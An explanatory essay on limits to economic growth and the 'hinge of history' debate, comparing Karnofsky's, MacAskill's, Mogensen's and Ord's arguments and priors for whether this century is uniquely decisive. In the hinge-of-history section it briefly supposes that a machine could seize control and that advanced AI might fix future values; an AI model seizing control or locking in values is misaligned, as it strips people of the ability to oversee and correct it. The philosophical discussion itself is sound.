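Even if today's growth is not the largest change ever, it may be impossible to sustain. Karnofsky's argument for this goes back to Hanson. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

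The calculation doesn't strictly prove that growth must end, because economic value can grow without using more matter. A better song, for example, can be worth more without using more atoms. Karnofsky accepts that people might get that much value out of each atom, but he thinks it would require a far more radical transformation than any in history.

Energy sets a stricter limit. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, it would equal the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500. After that, the economy could keep growing only if people kept finding ways to produce more with the same energy.

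If AI caused an explosion in growth, it would have to be brief, because the faster the economy grows, the sooner it reaches these limits. By Karnofsky's count of atoms, an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years, which is roughly 240 doublings in either case.

The limit to growth doesn't single out the present century. Karnofsky concludes that the twentieth and twenty-first centuries are the two fastest-growing so far, and that this one is probably among the 80 or so fastest of all time. He gets that number by dividing 8,200 years into centuries. If nothing else distinguished those centuries, the chance that this one was the fastest would be about 1 in 80. He thinks AI could make this century the fastest by a wide margin, but that claim depends on evidence about AI rather than on the limit to growth.

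The argument therefore identifies a special period of some thousands of years, which is brief only in comparison with the history of life.

### Room for later surges

Growth could surge more than once even if the size of the economy is limited. Suppose AI made the economy double every month for 40 months. Output would rise about a trillionfold, but this would use only 40 of the roughly 240 possible doublings. After a long pause, another invention could start a second surge of the same size, and there would still be room for four more. The energy calculation, which assumes that output rises in step with energy use, leaves only about 80 doublings, but that is enough for two such surges.

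Fast growth could also happen again after a collapse. A war or pandemic might reduce the economy to a small fraction of its size, and it could then grow quickly for centuries without passing its earlier peak. Karnofsky's estimate of 80 fast centuries assumes that this doesn't happen repeatedly.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilization would probably recover from such a collapse. People invented farming independently in several places, so it was probably not a rare accident, and they took only thousands of years to go from farming to industry. In response to worries that earlier generations have used up the coal a second industrial revolution would need, MacAskill notes that a single American mine has 1.2 billion tons of recoverable coal, more than the whole world used from 1770 to 1830.

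Knowledge could rise a second time only if people had first lost most of it. Machines may make such a loss less likely, because people can copy a machine's contents exactly and keep the copies in many places. But a society without electricity could not run or read those copies.

Spreading through space could keep the economy growing without any new discoveries, but not at today's rate for long. A civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. If resources are spread evenly, its growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.03% after 10,000 years. Faster growth would then require using the same resources better.

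None of this shows that later surges will happen. If technology came close to the limits set by physics, the only surges still possible might be recoveries from collapse. The present rise would be unrepeatable only if it continued until little remained to discover, and a trillionfold rise in output wouldn't prove that it had reached that point.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the present was uniquely decisive. In 1984 he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. "We live during the hinge of history", he wrote in 2011, citing the speed of recent change and the powers people would soon gain to transform themselves. He thought that if humanity acted wisely, it would survive this period and could spread through the galaxy, where no single disaster could end it.

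MacAskill describes two views that could support the claim. The first is that extinction risk has been unusually high since the invention of nuclear weapons, and will stay high until people become wiser or settle other planets. The second is that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it make their values permanent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think advanced AI could be that technology, because its goals, or those of the people who control it, might determine the whole future.

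Neither view requires a large rise in growth. A machine could seize control during a decade of ordinary economic growth, and a world that learned ten times as fast could still keep making and reversing its choices. If someone fixed the values of all later civilisation, the event would be decisive and unrepeatable, whatever happened to economic output.

MacAskill tests a narrower claim than Parfit's, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing it. The claim matters to people deciding when to spend money on helping future generations. Money invested at 5% above inflation would grow 17,000-fold in two centuries, so waiting makes sense unless the opportunities today are exceptionally good.

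A time can be decisive without being influential in this sense. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal, but nobody could have put money to good use then. So his arguments against the narrower claim about influence do not necessarily show that the present is not decisive.

### The argument from low probability

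MacAskill's main argument is about the prior, the probability someone should assign before looking at the specific evidence. If there will be a hundred trillion people, and each is equally likely to be among the million most influential, the prior for any one of them is 1 in 100 million. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion of them, and the prior falls to 1 in a million trillion.

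Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill says a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case that we live at the hinge rests mostly on informal arguments about future technology, so he doubts it is anywhere near strong enough.

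He finds the claim suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but a player who sees a jumbled order has no reason to doubt the shuffle. If the cards come out in perfect order, probably nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time in history should consider whether they have made a mistake. People notice what is happening around them more easily than what happened long ago, and those who want action on a danger may be too ready to believe that it is large.

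One of his examples is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, who urged his king to conquer the rival states. "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," he said. Qin unified China in 221 BC, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si was right that his time was important for China, but we have little reason to think it was the most influential in human history.

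People have also made the opposite mistake. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius noticed that shipbuilding and music were still improving, and took this as a sign that the world was young. He was wrong about the world's age, and the progress of his time was very unusual by historical standards. Past errors are a reason to be cautious about judging one's own time, but they don't justify assuming that every time is ordinary.

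### How the choice of prior changes the answer

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit worried that humanity might not survive, while MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population. On that version, people who knew they lived at the hinge would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because they would already know humanity survives.

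Mogensen allows for extinction by averaging 1/N, where N is the number of people, instead of dividing 1 by the average of N. The two results can differ enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that ten million more will follow. The chance that this century is the most influential is then slightly over 10%, because if it is the last, no later century can surpass it. Dividing 1 by the average number of centuries, about nine million, would wrongly give about 1 in 9 million.

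This reply makes Parfit's claim that the present could be decisive plausible again, but nearly all the extra probability comes from cases in which humanity dies out. It does little to support the idea that people today will settle the fate of a long and flourishing civilisation, and even less to support the idea that this is when intelligence grows fastest.

Discussing an early version of MacAskill's essay, Toby Ord proposed a different starting point. He treats the decisive event as one of unknown frequency that hasn't happened yet. Under a standard choice called the Jeffreys prior, an event that hasn't happened in n centuries has a 1/(2n + 2) chance of happening in the next. The longer the event goes without happening, the lower its chance in any particular century.

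MacAskill replies that this depends heavily on what we count. The chance is 1 in 6,002 if we count from the first *Homo sapiens*, when n is about 3,000, but 1 in 242 if we count from the beginning of farming, when n is about 120. He also objects that Ord's method makes it very likely that the most influential people lived in the past. With 3,000 centuries, the method implies a 99% chance, before we consider any evidence, that the event would already have happened.

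Karnofsky uses more of what we know about the present. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, we live very near its beginning, when a few people can affect a much larger share of it. He suggests a 10% chance that people will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for that launch. He accepts that this figure is still about a hundred times lower than his estimate of a 15% to 30% chance that ours is the most important century, so he needs further evidence about AI to close the gap.

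To see how much the prior matters, suppose that a decisive century would always look decisive to the people living in it, and that one ordinary century in a hundred would look decisive too. If this century looks decisive, that multiplies the odds that it is by 100. The table treats every prior as the chance that this century is the decisive one, although the proposals define that slightly differently.

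| Starting assumption | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million centuries, all equally likely | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord's method, counting from *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 6,002 | 1.6% |
| Karnofsky's estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Ord's method, counting from farming | 1 in 242 | 29% |
| Mogensen's method, with a 10% chance that this century is the last | 1 in 10 | 92% |

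The evidence is the same in every row, so the choice of prior can affect the conclusion more than anything we have learned about AI. In the first row, about 100,000 ordinary centuries would look decisive for every century that really was decisive.

A prior that treats all centuries alike is a poor choice, because we know that ours is early, that everyone lives on one planet, and that technology is changing unusually fast. MacAskill prefers to treat these facts as evidence rather than build them into the prior. The answer should be the same either way, as long as we count each fact only once. He agrees that they raise the probability a great deal, and considers fast growth the strongest argument, since people who invent things quickly are more likely to come across a technology that determines the future.

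But these facts apply to later centuries too. MacAskill thinks people may live mainly on Earth for thousands of years, and after that mainly within the solar system, where messages take hours at most. One group could still influence all of civilisation throughout that time. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, about the same period as in Karnofsky's growth argument. Narrowing this to the present century would require showing that AI can permanently set the course of the future and will do so soon.

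MacAskill also argues from past trends that later people will be more influential because they will know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, so he could hardly have made good plans for the distant future. Mogensen replies that earlier people shape what later people know, want and can do, so the comparison depends on counting much of earlier people's influence as investment.

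The trend also depends on knowledge continuing to grow, and MacAskill expects that growth to slow eventually. If machines soon learned most of what can be learned, later generations would have little advantage in knowledge, but people living halfway through this rise in knowledge would still have half left to learn. By MacAskill's reasoning, the most influential people might then be those who lived just after the rise, when they knew nearly everything and civilisation was still small.
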